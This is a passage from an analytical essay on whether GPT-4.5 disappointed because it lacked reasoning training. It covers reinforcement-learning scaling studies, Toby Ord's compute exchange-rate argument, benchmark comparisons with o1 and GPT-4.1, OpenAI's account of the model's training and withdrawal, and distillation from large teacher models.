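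The best number of rollouts per task also differs between models. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that it rises with the budget and then levels off at a point that depends on the model's capacity, the number of problems and their difficulty.

### Sharpening or discovery

These experiments measure how much reinforcement learning adds, but researchers also disagree about what it adds. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning that the base model could already produce. They used pass@k, the measure Meta used to find hard tasks for Behemoth. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base model matched or overtook them when both had many attempts.

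Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves one in 20% of its attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only one, so the share solved falls from about 100% to 50%.

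Several groups have replied. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and reported that long training widened the range of problems it could solve. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the literature, some other researchers found that models learned to combine old skills into new ones, while others found that they did so on some problems and failed on others. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure, since the comparison can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer. Lucky guesses are a problem because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

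Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Like Yue and colleagues, they usually found that reinforcement learning raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding some coding problems to the training data reversed the change on a coding benchmark.

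They also sorted the Qwen model's solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, which fits sharpening. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of 16-answer samples. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that making rare strategies more common can widen the range of problems a model solves even if it learns no new strategies.

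Shen and colleagues studied chess, where they could follow individual moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong one. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed the rate of success within 16 attempts, while further pretraining improved it more.

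If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a base model, bringing out what it can already do now and then, the result depends on the range of the base. A larger base has more range, so sharpening supports the case that GPT-4.5 could have gained more from reinforcement learning. Discovery, in which training teaches the model new abilities, would weaken that case, because a developer could then make up for a small base with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's decision to keep training models of GPT-4o's size would look like a good one, however well developed its recipes for larger models were. The evidence so far leans towards sharpening on problems that the base sometimes solves, with some discovery on those it almost never solves.

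### Ord's exchange rate

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep adding much to a model, whatever its size. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from late 2025, Ord compared it with letting the finished model think for longer, and concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

The 10,000-fold figure comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times as much thinking raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Using 33 points per hundredfold increase, without rounding the slope to half, gives about 4,000. OpenAI's later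 curve for o1 and o3 rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which gives about 7,500. The exact number is uncertain, but all three estimates are of roughly the same order of magnitude.

Ord extends the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier studies, one on board games, estimated that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so matching one full GPT generation would take a millionfold increase. Like Epoch AI, Ord thinks the gains so far took little extra compute only because post-training started so small. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had reached the same compute as its pretraining by July 2025. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord expected one or two more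 jumps beyond GPT-5 before these low-compute gains ran out.

This weakens the explanation less than it seems to. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so the early part of the curve, where gains take little compute, was still open to it. By Ord's numbers, a large base also seems hard to replace. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and by Ord's conversion a tenfold step is worth 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A model with $20 million of pretraining and $200,000 of reinforcement learning would therefore need $200 million of reinforcement learning to match a model with $200 million of pretraining and similar reinforcement learning.

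Ord's argument is more troubling when applied to the cost of using such a model. In Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training helped somewhat at a fixed answer length, but most of the improvement came from thinking about 30 times as long. If GPT-4.5 had needed the same increase, a 7.5-cent answer would have cost $2.25, and few customers would have paid that even for a real improvement.

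The blogger tmychow disputes this last step, arguing that a bigger model needs fewer thinking tokens to reach the same answer and will eventually be cheaper to run. Ord's own conversion supports this. If 100 times as much pretraining is worth 1,000 times as much thinking, ten times as much pretraining is worth about 32 times as much thinking. GPT-4.5's output price was ten times GPT-4o's launch price, so a reasoning version could have matched a reasoning GPT-4o for about a third of the money. That assumes the prices reflected costs and that both models gained equally from reasoning training. Tmychow also cites Dario Amodei's remark that the whole reason for scaling models up was that they had not been smart enough for preference training.

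Epoch AI's numbers conflict with Ord's more directly. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Under Ord's conversion, matching a tripling of pretraining compute would take 27 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI was describing the early months, when post-training budgets were tiny. Ord also had little data. The reinforcement learning curves come from one company, on one type of mathematics test, for models built on a base of GPT-4o's size, and the xAI chart had no numbers.

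Another objection, from the experiments on model size, is that the exchange rate is not constant. Khatri and colleagues raised a model's ceiling by nine points by changing the numerical precision, which took almost no extra compute. Scout needed a sixth of the smaller model's compute to reach the same level. If the slope of OpenAI's curves depends on the recipe and the base, then Ord measured how well OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025 worked on a mid-sized model. Better methods or a better base could shift the point at which gains stop coming from small amounts of compute. But in the chess results, a better base added only a couple of points per tenfold increase to the slope, which is too little to overturn Ord's conclusion without better recipes as well.

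### How far the results carry

The largest model in any of the size comparisons has 72 billion parameters, all of them active. Nesov guessed that GPT-4.5 had about 830 billion active parameters, more than eleven times as many. A curve fitted on small models can be wrong at that size. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues left out one size at a time and predicted its results from the others. The typical error was under 2 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and almost 5 for the largest, which is the only size that tests extrapolation upwards.

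Extrapolating a curve to more compute is also risky. Cheng and colleagues fitted their Qwen runs with both a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a curve that levels off, and the two fits were often nearly identical over the first 200 steps. When they continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

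The Qwen2.5 results may understate what a larger base gains, because the researchers treated parameter count as the only difference between models. In the chess experiments, the amount of pretraining data affected the speed of learning more than parameter count did. Developers normally increase both when they build a much larger base, so the gains, which levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 experiments, might level off later for a model like GPT-4.5. The Qwen2.5 experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models such as Behemoth.

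Nearly all of this work trains on mathematics, and the gains often don't extend to other subjects. The Qwen2.5 models improved on unseen mathematics benchmarks of every difficulty, but hardly at all on coding and science questions, and the larger ones became worse at logic puzzles. A very large base model's clearest advantages are in broad knowledge and writing. These experiments give good reason to think that reasoning training would have raised GPT-4.5's mathematics scores by at least as much as it raised a smaller model's. They provide much less evidence about whether it would have improved the qualities OpenAI wanted from such a large model.

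## GPT-4.5: a very large model released without reasoning training

GPT-4.5 is the best public test of whether a missing training stage can make a very large model disappointing, because OpenAI said it had left out reasoning training. OpenAI also published far more about GPT-4.5 than Meta did about Behemoth, including a launch post, a system card (a report on a model's training and safety tests) and benchmark scores that allow a direct comparison with OpenAI's smaller models.

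### What OpenAI scaled up

OpenAI's launch post of 27 February 2025 describes two ways to improve a model. One is "unsupervised learning", its term for pretraining, which adds knowledge and intuition, and the other is reasoning. OpenAI put GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 in the first category, and o1 and o3-mini in the second. It said it had used more compute and data for GPT-4.5 and changed the architecture and optimisation method, but it gave no figures.

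In the post, OpenAI also calls GPT-4.5 a step forward in scaling up post-training. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that its post-training was underdeveloped, because OpenAI meant supervised fine-tuning, preference training and some new techniques, not reasoning training. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) describes the new techniques as "scalable alignment techniques" that allow it to train larger models "with data derived from smaller models". It credits them with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation.

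The system card's statement about data from smaller models seems to concern alignment rather than pretraining. It appears under a heading about alignment and human collaboration, and a separate paragraph on datasets mentions only public data, data from partners and custom sets that OpenAI made itself. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* instead lists data generated by smaller models with the public and licensed data that OpenAI trained the model on. OpenAI does not identify the smaller models or say whether they supplied example answers, ratings or something else.

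The passage shows that OpenAI used material from weaker models in at least part of GPT-4.5's post-training. This saves compute because the large model does not have to write the examples. It could also limit the benefit, because a weaker model's examples may be no better than what GPT-4.5 would have written without them.

According to two former employees cited in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but the model never showed the broad leap in ability that the name required. A day before that article, Fortune (2025) had reported that OpenAI's approach of training ever larger models on ever more data "had reached the top of the curve".

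Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, gave another reason for the name in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025). He said that OpenAI named models by how much compute and efficiency had grown, and that this one matched what a 4.5 should be. OpenAI's convention was a hundredfold increase for each whole number, so a tenfold increase is half a step on a logarithmic scale. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had hoped that better methods would make up for the missing factor of ten.

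### Size and price

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size. In an Interconnects article, Nathan Lambert guesses that it has 5 to 7 trillion total parameters, about 600 billion of them active, and that it used ten times GPT-4's training compute, based on five times the parameters and twice the data. These numbers are not quite consistent. Lambert puts GPT-4 at about 200 billion active parameters, so GPT-4.5 would have three times as many, and with twice the data it would need only six times the compute. A tenfold increase would require about a trillion active parameters. Lambert warns that his estimates have large error bars, and Kahn cites outside experts who guessed 4 or 5 trillion total parameters.

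At launch, GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. A conversation in which the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would cost $1.65 with GPT-4.5 and $0.06 with GPT-4o. Developers on any paid tier could use GPT-4.5 from the first day, but in ChatGPT only subscribers paying $200 a month could. Kahn reports that other ChatGPT users had to wait until the next week because OpenAI was short of computing capacity.

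### Where it led and where it trailed

The scores below come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, and from *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of a cheaper model. The table includes GPT-4.1 because, like GPT-4.5, it is not a reasoning model. The GPT-4o scores are for the November 2024 version.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini (high) | GPT-4.1 |
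|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.8% | 62.5% | 42.6% | 13.8% | 41.6% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% | 48.1% |
| MATH (easier competition problems) | 68.5% | 87.1% | 96.4% | 97.9% | 82.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% | 54.6% |
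| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | $163,000 | $186,000 | $160,000 | $90,000 | $176,000 |
| Following hard instructions | 29.2% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 49.1% |

Differences of a few points between these scores mean little, because some of the scores depend on how OpenAI ran the test. GPT-4o's GPQA score rises from 46% to about 54% when a model, instead of a simple text-matching rule, picks out its final answer. In the launch post, which shows OpenAI's best internal results, o3-mini scored 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified, almost 12 points more than in the table.

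GPT-4.5's clearest lead was in factual recall. It answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while even o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answered 49.4%. Scores on this test seem to depend mainly on the size of the base model. OpenAI's small models (GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano) all scored between about 7% and 20%, with or without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 also led on PersonQA, which asks questions about people, with 78% correct, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o.

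GPT-4.5 was poor at recognising what it did not know. In the launch post, it answered 62.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, so it declined to answer only about 0.4%, compared with about 9% for o1. Post-training normally teaches a model when to decline, so this is one sign, outside mathematics, that GPT-4.5's post-training was thin.

GPT-4.5 trailed the reasoning models most in competition mathematics, where o3-mini solved more than twice as many AIME problems. It also did worse than the reasoning models at fixing bugs and editing code, but it earned the most on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance jobs scored by the fees a model would have received. In some of those jobs, the model acts as a manager and chooses between several proposed solutions. According to the system card, GPT-4.5 solved 44% of the management tasks and 20% of the programming tasks, slightly more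 than o1.

The research organisation METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 as an agent and found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 30 minutes. It ran these tests quickly, with software designed for o1.

### Why the pattern fits a missing training stage

OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis. The difference between those two models therefore roughly measures what reasoning training adds, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 roughly measures what a larger base model adds. The table gives both differences in percentage points. The last column estimates how GPT-4.5 would have scored if reasoning training had helped it as much as it helped GPT-4o.

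| Test | GPT-4o to o1 | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Estimate for GPT-4.5 with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | +3.8 | +23.7 | 66% |
| GPQA | +29.7 | +23.5 | 89% |
| AIME 2024 | +61.2 | +23.6 | 92% |
| MATH | +27.9 | +18.6 | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified | +7.8 | +4.8 | 46% |
| Aider polyglot, diff format | +43.5 | +26.7 | 86% |

A score cannot rise above 100%, so the estimate uses odds, the number of successes per failure:

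estimated odds = odds of GPT-4.5 × (odds of o1 / odds of GPT-4o)

On AIME, the odds of success (successes per failure) are 0.15 for GPT-4o and 2.89 for o1, so reasoning training multiplied them by about 19. GPT-4.5 has odds of 0.58. The same multiplier would raise these to about 11, a success rate of 92%.

The larger base brought more factual knowledge, while reasoning training added almost none. In mathematics, reasoning training added far more than the larger base did. A very large model without reasoning training should therefore have more factual knowledge than its rivals but score lower in mathematics, as GPT-4.5 did. The estimates also suggest that OpenAI gave up a good deal of performance by releasing GPT-4.5 without reasoning training. A reasoning version would have scored an estimated 89% on GPQA, compared with about 83% for o3. Using the higher GPQA score for GPT-4o lowers the estimate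 to 86%, which is still above o3's score.

The calculation assumes that reasoning training helps a larger base as much as a smaller one. The experiments on model size make this plausible for mathematics but provide little evidence about other subjects. The calculation also assumes that a larger base and reasoning training correct different mistakes. If both mostly correct the same ones, the true scores would be lower.

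The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is only 46%, lower than GPT-4.1's score without reasoning training. If this is right, giving GPT-4.5 the same training as o1 would not have made it a strong programming assistant, and programming was the area in which Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

### The comparison with GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 is the hardest case for the claim that GPT-4.5 only lacked reasoning training. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, about a nineteenth of GPT-4.5's output price, and OpenAI said it was also much faster. It is almost certainly a much smaller model. Yet it solved 54.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI used 477 tasks, so the gap is about 79 of them. (The text of the announcement gives GPT-4.1 a lead of 26.6 points, but the scores in its own table and in the earlier launch post put it at 16.6.)

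GPT-4.1's lead in mathematics is less certain. It scored 11 points higher on AIME, a difference of three or four problems out of 30, but 5 points lower on the larger MATH test.

Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4.1 is a reasoning model, so the lack of reasoning training cannot explain the coding gap between them. OpenAI's announcement gives part of the reason. The company trained GPT-4.1 specifically to output code changes in a standard format, and worked with developers on the tasks that mattered to them. GPT-4.5 could presumably have had this ordinary post-training too. The gap therefore supports the broader claim that GPT-4.5's recipe was poor for its size, or at least that OpenAI had not spent much effort on its coding.

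Better pretraining data could also explain GPT-4.1's advantage over GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, compared with October 2023 for GPT-4.5, and it may have seen more or better code. OpenAI has not published base-model scores for the two models that would separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

GPT-4.5 followed instructions better than GPT-4.1. On OpenAI's hard internal test it beat every other model in the table, including both reasoning models, and it led GPT-4.1 by 43.8% to 38.3% on MultiChallenge, which tests instructions spread over a long conversation. The preference training that OpenAI did give GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have worked well.

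Scores in the system card also suggest that more training was still improving the model. On a set of agent tasks, such as setting up a server, a version from before OpenAI's safety measures scored 25% and the finished model scored 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 35% and 38%. OpenAI does not explain the gains, but it warns that further fine-tuning or longer rollouts could bring out more capability than its tests found.

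### Was the model on trend for its compute?

If GPT-4.5 had performed worse than its pretraining compute predicted, the problem would probably be in the base model. But on launch day Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models and that it performed as expected. Asked whether returns were tailing off, Chen answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns."

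Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, and overstated at least one figure. Chen said almost 70% of testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for professional work, but the highest share in the launch post is 63.2%.

The public scores support Chen's main claim, though. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI wrote at the time that a tenfold increase in training compute had usually added about 10 points on GPQA and 20 on MATH. GPT-4.5 scored 27 points higher on GPQA and 23 higher on MATH than a GPT-4 Turbo preview from November 2023. It gained 24 and 19 points over the November 2024 GPT-4o, but only 16 and 11 over the August 2024 GPT-4o, which scored higher than the November version on both tests.

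The result depends on which earlier model GPT-4.5 is compared with, because OpenAI kept improving the post-training of its smaller models. GPT-4o's pretraining compute is also unknown, and if it was well above GPT-4's, the increase from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was less than tenfold. GPT-4.5 did better than Sevilla's rule predicts in all three comparisons on GPQA, but fell clearly short in one of the three on MATH. A badly flawed base model would be unlikely to do this well.

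### The critics and Lambert

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, saw GPT-4.5 as proof that scaling had reached its limit. Before the launch, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, he called the model, then known as Orion, OpenAI's last great attempt at pure scaling and said it had failed. He inferred that OpenAI wanted to release it because the company could not improve it further. On launch day, he called GPT-4.5 mostly a "nothing burger" and pointed out that it still made things up and made silly errors. He also said it was barely better than the latest Claude on some measures, and that xAI's similarly massive Grok 3 had been just as underwhelming.

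Marcus was right that GPT-4.5 was not the leap many people had expected from a GPT-5, even though OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute as on GPT-4. But scaling laws predict pretraining loss, and Marcus did not show that GPT-4.5 had missed that prediction. The comparison with Claude is also a poor test of the base model, since Anthropic had put much more work into post-training for code.

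Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, took a middle position. He wrote that o1's better performance on most problems showed that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025. He still saw a future for pretraining, but thought developers should wait until the easy gains from reasoning had run out. On this view, OpenAI had a better use for its chips than pretraining GPT-4.5, and did not make a mistake in post-training it.

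Lambert's analysis comes closest to the post-training explanation. Lambert said GPT-4.5 went from great to "really great" compared with GPT-4o, which is harder to notice than GPT-4's step from okay to good. Lambert thought OpenAI had probably finished training the model long before and had been using it to help train others, because its knowledge stopped in 2023. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was still post-training Orion in November 2024, which is compatible with Lambert's account if Lambert meant that pretraining had finished.

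Lambert also cited DeepSeek's finding that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models, and expected GPT-4.5 to matter most once OpenAI combined it with reasoning. Lambert wrote that within as little as a year, most models would be as large as GPT-4.5 and would run fast. OpenAI instead made GPT-5, released later that year, smaller than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this choice to the time and compute that post-training a large model requires.

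### OpenAI's account of the run

Lockwood quotes at length from a video OpenAI released in April 2025, in which members of the team discussed how they had pretrained GPT-4.5. The team had done several very large trial runs first, but the early stages of the real run were so slow that the estimated time to completion was about two years. Engineers then fixed a few problems during the run, which made it much faster and brought the estimate down to a realistic length.

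The team watched the loss curves closely. One member said that curves that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time. Chen had made a similar point to Kantrowitz about reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the run, saying the company does this with all its large models, including GPT-4 and the reasoning models.

The team measured loss on OpenAI's internal code because they were certain that the model had not seen it in training. One member said that predictable loss was a defining feature of the GPT models, and that "a few extra bits" of improvement in loss had given GPT-4.5 its common sense and grasp of nuance. These remarks suggest, but don't state, that GPT-4.5 hit its target loss.

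Another remark supports the rival explanation that data was the problem. A team member said that compute had been the main constraint until GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on, data had become the tighter limit for some parts of the training. The team expected progress to come from learning more from the same data, with gains of 10% or 20% at a time. A shortage of data might have made GPT-4.5 weaker than ten times the compute would otherwise have allowed, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI has not published the loss it predicted for the model.

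The quoted passages cover only pretraining and the machines it ran on. They describe a difficult run that ended well, but they don't explain how OpenAI post-trained the model or why it left out reasoning training.

### Changes that worked only on small models

The Information's *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5* first reported that some of OpenAI's changes worked on smaller models but not on larger ones. The Decoder's summary makes clear that these were changes to pretraining, so they are not evidence that a post-training recipe failed at scale.

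How much the failures hurt GPT-4.5 depends on when OpenAI noticed them. If they showed up in the trial runs, the team could have dropped the changes before the main run. The base model would then be as good as the older methods allowed, but without the extra gains OpenAI had hoped for. If they showed up late in the main run, they could have damaged the model itself. The first possibility fits better with Chen's statement and the benchmark trend. It would also explain why former employees remembered a disappointment while Chen described a model that was on target. The employees may have been comparing GPT-4.5 with the gains OpenAI had hoped for, and Chen with the older trend.

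### Whether OpenAI trained a reasoning version

OpenAI never released a reasoning model that it described as built on GPT-4.5, though it had considered the idea. In November 2024, The Information wrote that OpenAI could now build reasoning into models such as Orion and might sell them under the "o" name. The Information also reported that Sam Altman, asked about plans for the next GPT, had said the company was prioritizing o1 and its successors and lacked the compute to launch many things in parallel.

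The launch post said that models like GPT-4.5 would become "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents". Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI could use the model's knowledge for its reasoning models in the future, because a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason. Both statements show a plan to combine very large models with reasoning training, but neither specified that OpenAI would do this with GPT-4.5 itself. Chen also attributed the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 partly to OpenAI's focus on reasoning.

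Lambert suggested that OpenAI might already be training a reasoning model on GPT-4.5 and using it to teach smaller ones. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* counts GPT-4.5 among OpenAI's recent base models, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but notes that the company does not disclose which of its models derive from which. An internal reasoning version may therefore have existed. If it did, OpenAI found it either not good enough to release or too expensive to run, and high running costs would not be evidence that the training had failed.

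### Withdrawal

On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its API, the interface through which developers use its models. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1, which it announced the same day, offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost and with less delay. It promised to carry over the creativity, humour and writing quality that users had liked. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 14 July 2025 as the shutdown date and GPT-4.1 as the replacement, so GPT-4.5 was available to developers for four and a half months.

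GPT-4.5 lasted much longer in ChatGPT, where paying users could still choose it in their settings until summer 2026. The *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026 announced that OpenAI would remove it from ChatGPT on 27 June, sixteen months after its launch, as one of several older models that few people used.

High price alone does not explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API so quickly. The company kept selling the original March 2023 GPT-4 to developers until March 2026, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, even though newer models were far cheaper. But it offered GPT-4.5 only as a preview, and said from the start that it had to weigh using chips to serve the model against using them to build its next ones.

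## Using a large model as a teacher, and teaching it from smaller ones

GPT-4.5 may have been more useful to OpenAI than its short time in the API suggests, since Lambert thought the company was using it to train other models. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers or token probabilities, so a developer can use a model that is too expensive to sell to improve a cheaper one. A small model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning can also teach a new, larger base model, which might spare the developer much of the slow training at full size.

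### What a large teacher provides

A large model can write the example answers that a smaller one learns to imitate. For coding tasks, developers often have the large model write several solutions to each problem, then run the tests and keep only the solutions that pass. The large model can also score the smaller model's answers during preference training.

Neither job takes many tokens compared with a public release. If a developer had the large model write a million examples of 5,000 tokens each, those 5 billion tokens would cost $375,000 at $75 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for the previous Opus. If only one solution in ten passed the tests, getting a million would cost $3.75 million. Customers who used a trillion output tokens would pay $75 million at the same price, or $15 million at Sonnet's. The developer pays for the large model's output once, and customers then use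 the cheaper student.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus as a teacher, according to SemiAnalysis. In *Scaling Laws* (December 2024), Patel, Nishball and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it had performed well and scaled as it should. Anthropic then used Opus to write training data and judge answers, added data from users, and produced the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. By their account, Sonnet improved significantly while its running costs barely changed, so releasing Opus as well made no economic sense. Press reports, by contrast, described Opus as too weak for its size and cost.

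In January 2025, Amodei responded to the rumours in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that no "larger or more expensive model" had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He also said that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly between late January and late April 2024. That fits the version Anthropic released in June, but SemiAnalysis was writing about the October update. Both accounts could be true if Amodei meant only the original Sonnet. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, interpreted the denial more broadly, as ruling out training data from an unreleased Opus. If that is what he meant, either SemiAnalysis or Amodei is wrong.

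The losses Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that Sonnet's October gains came mostly from post-training. Opus could have contributed to those gains, but so could better data from people or other models.

The accounts also conflict on how good Opus was, and Amodei's essay does not resolve this. He writes that AI companies sometimes train larger models that are not yet ready or need more than one attempt, but he does not name Opus.

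Anthropic's decision not to release Opus is weak evidence about its post-training. A developer might hold a model back because its base model is poor, because the post-training is unfinished, or because a smaller model serves customers nearly as well for a fifth of the price. Using the model as a teacher doesn't show which reason applies, because a teacher only has to be better than its student at the tasks it teaches. Meta used Behemoth to teach the smaller Llama 4 models and then shelved it after reports of weak results.

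If SemiAnalysis is right, Opus is slight evidence against the post-training explanation, because Anthropic must have post-trained it well enough to write and judge useful answers. Even if the press reports are right, they don't identify which stage of training fell short. A direct test would be to apply Anthropic's later post-training methods to Opus's base model, but Anthropic has published no such test.

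### On-policy distillation, step by step

A student model that imitates a teacher's finished answers sees only the situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has not been trained to recover, and the errors build up over a long answer. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won, ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves.

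One round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts a task, and the system records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and computes the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
3. Each token receives a reward, ln p(teacher) − ln p(student).
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

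Over many rollouts, this minimises

loss = average over the student's rollouts of Σ [ln p(student, token t) − ln p(teacher, token t)]

which is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities everywhere. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.47.

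Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, with 235 billion parameters, penalised most heavily the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole rollout wrong without locating the mistake.

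The teacher only reads, so it can process a whole rollout in a single pass. Counting operations as for direct reinforcement learning, each token costs

8 × N(student) + 2 × N(teacher)

where N is again the number of active parameters. The first term is the cost of reinforcement learning alone, so any saving has to come from needing fewer tokens. If the teacher is a tenth of the student's size, it adds only 2.5%.

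According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, the teacher and student may have different architectures but must divide text into the same tokens.

### Measured savings with a larger teacher

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the best-known comparison of training compute. Alibaba continued training the same 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on a teacher's answers, in two ways.

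| Further training | Chip-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the chip time. It raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test, while reinforcement learning left the share unchanged. This comparison excludes the chip time used to train the teacher, so distillation saves chip time only if the developer already has a teacher.

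Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on another 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 60% on AIME after fine-tuning on 400,000 examples. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70% and took 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, with teacher and student each accounting for about half. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning examples would have taken 9 times as much compute if the examples already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. These multiples are rough because they rely on extrapolating a curve from 400,000 examples to two million.

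A very large gap between teacher and student can slow the transfer. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) taught a model with 1.7 billion parameters from several specialist models at once. On a set of agent tasks, on-policy distillation from specialists with 8 billion parameters recovered 73% of their skill, while plain imitation of their answers recovered 99%. But imitation lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for on-policy distillation.

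### When the teacher is smaller than the student

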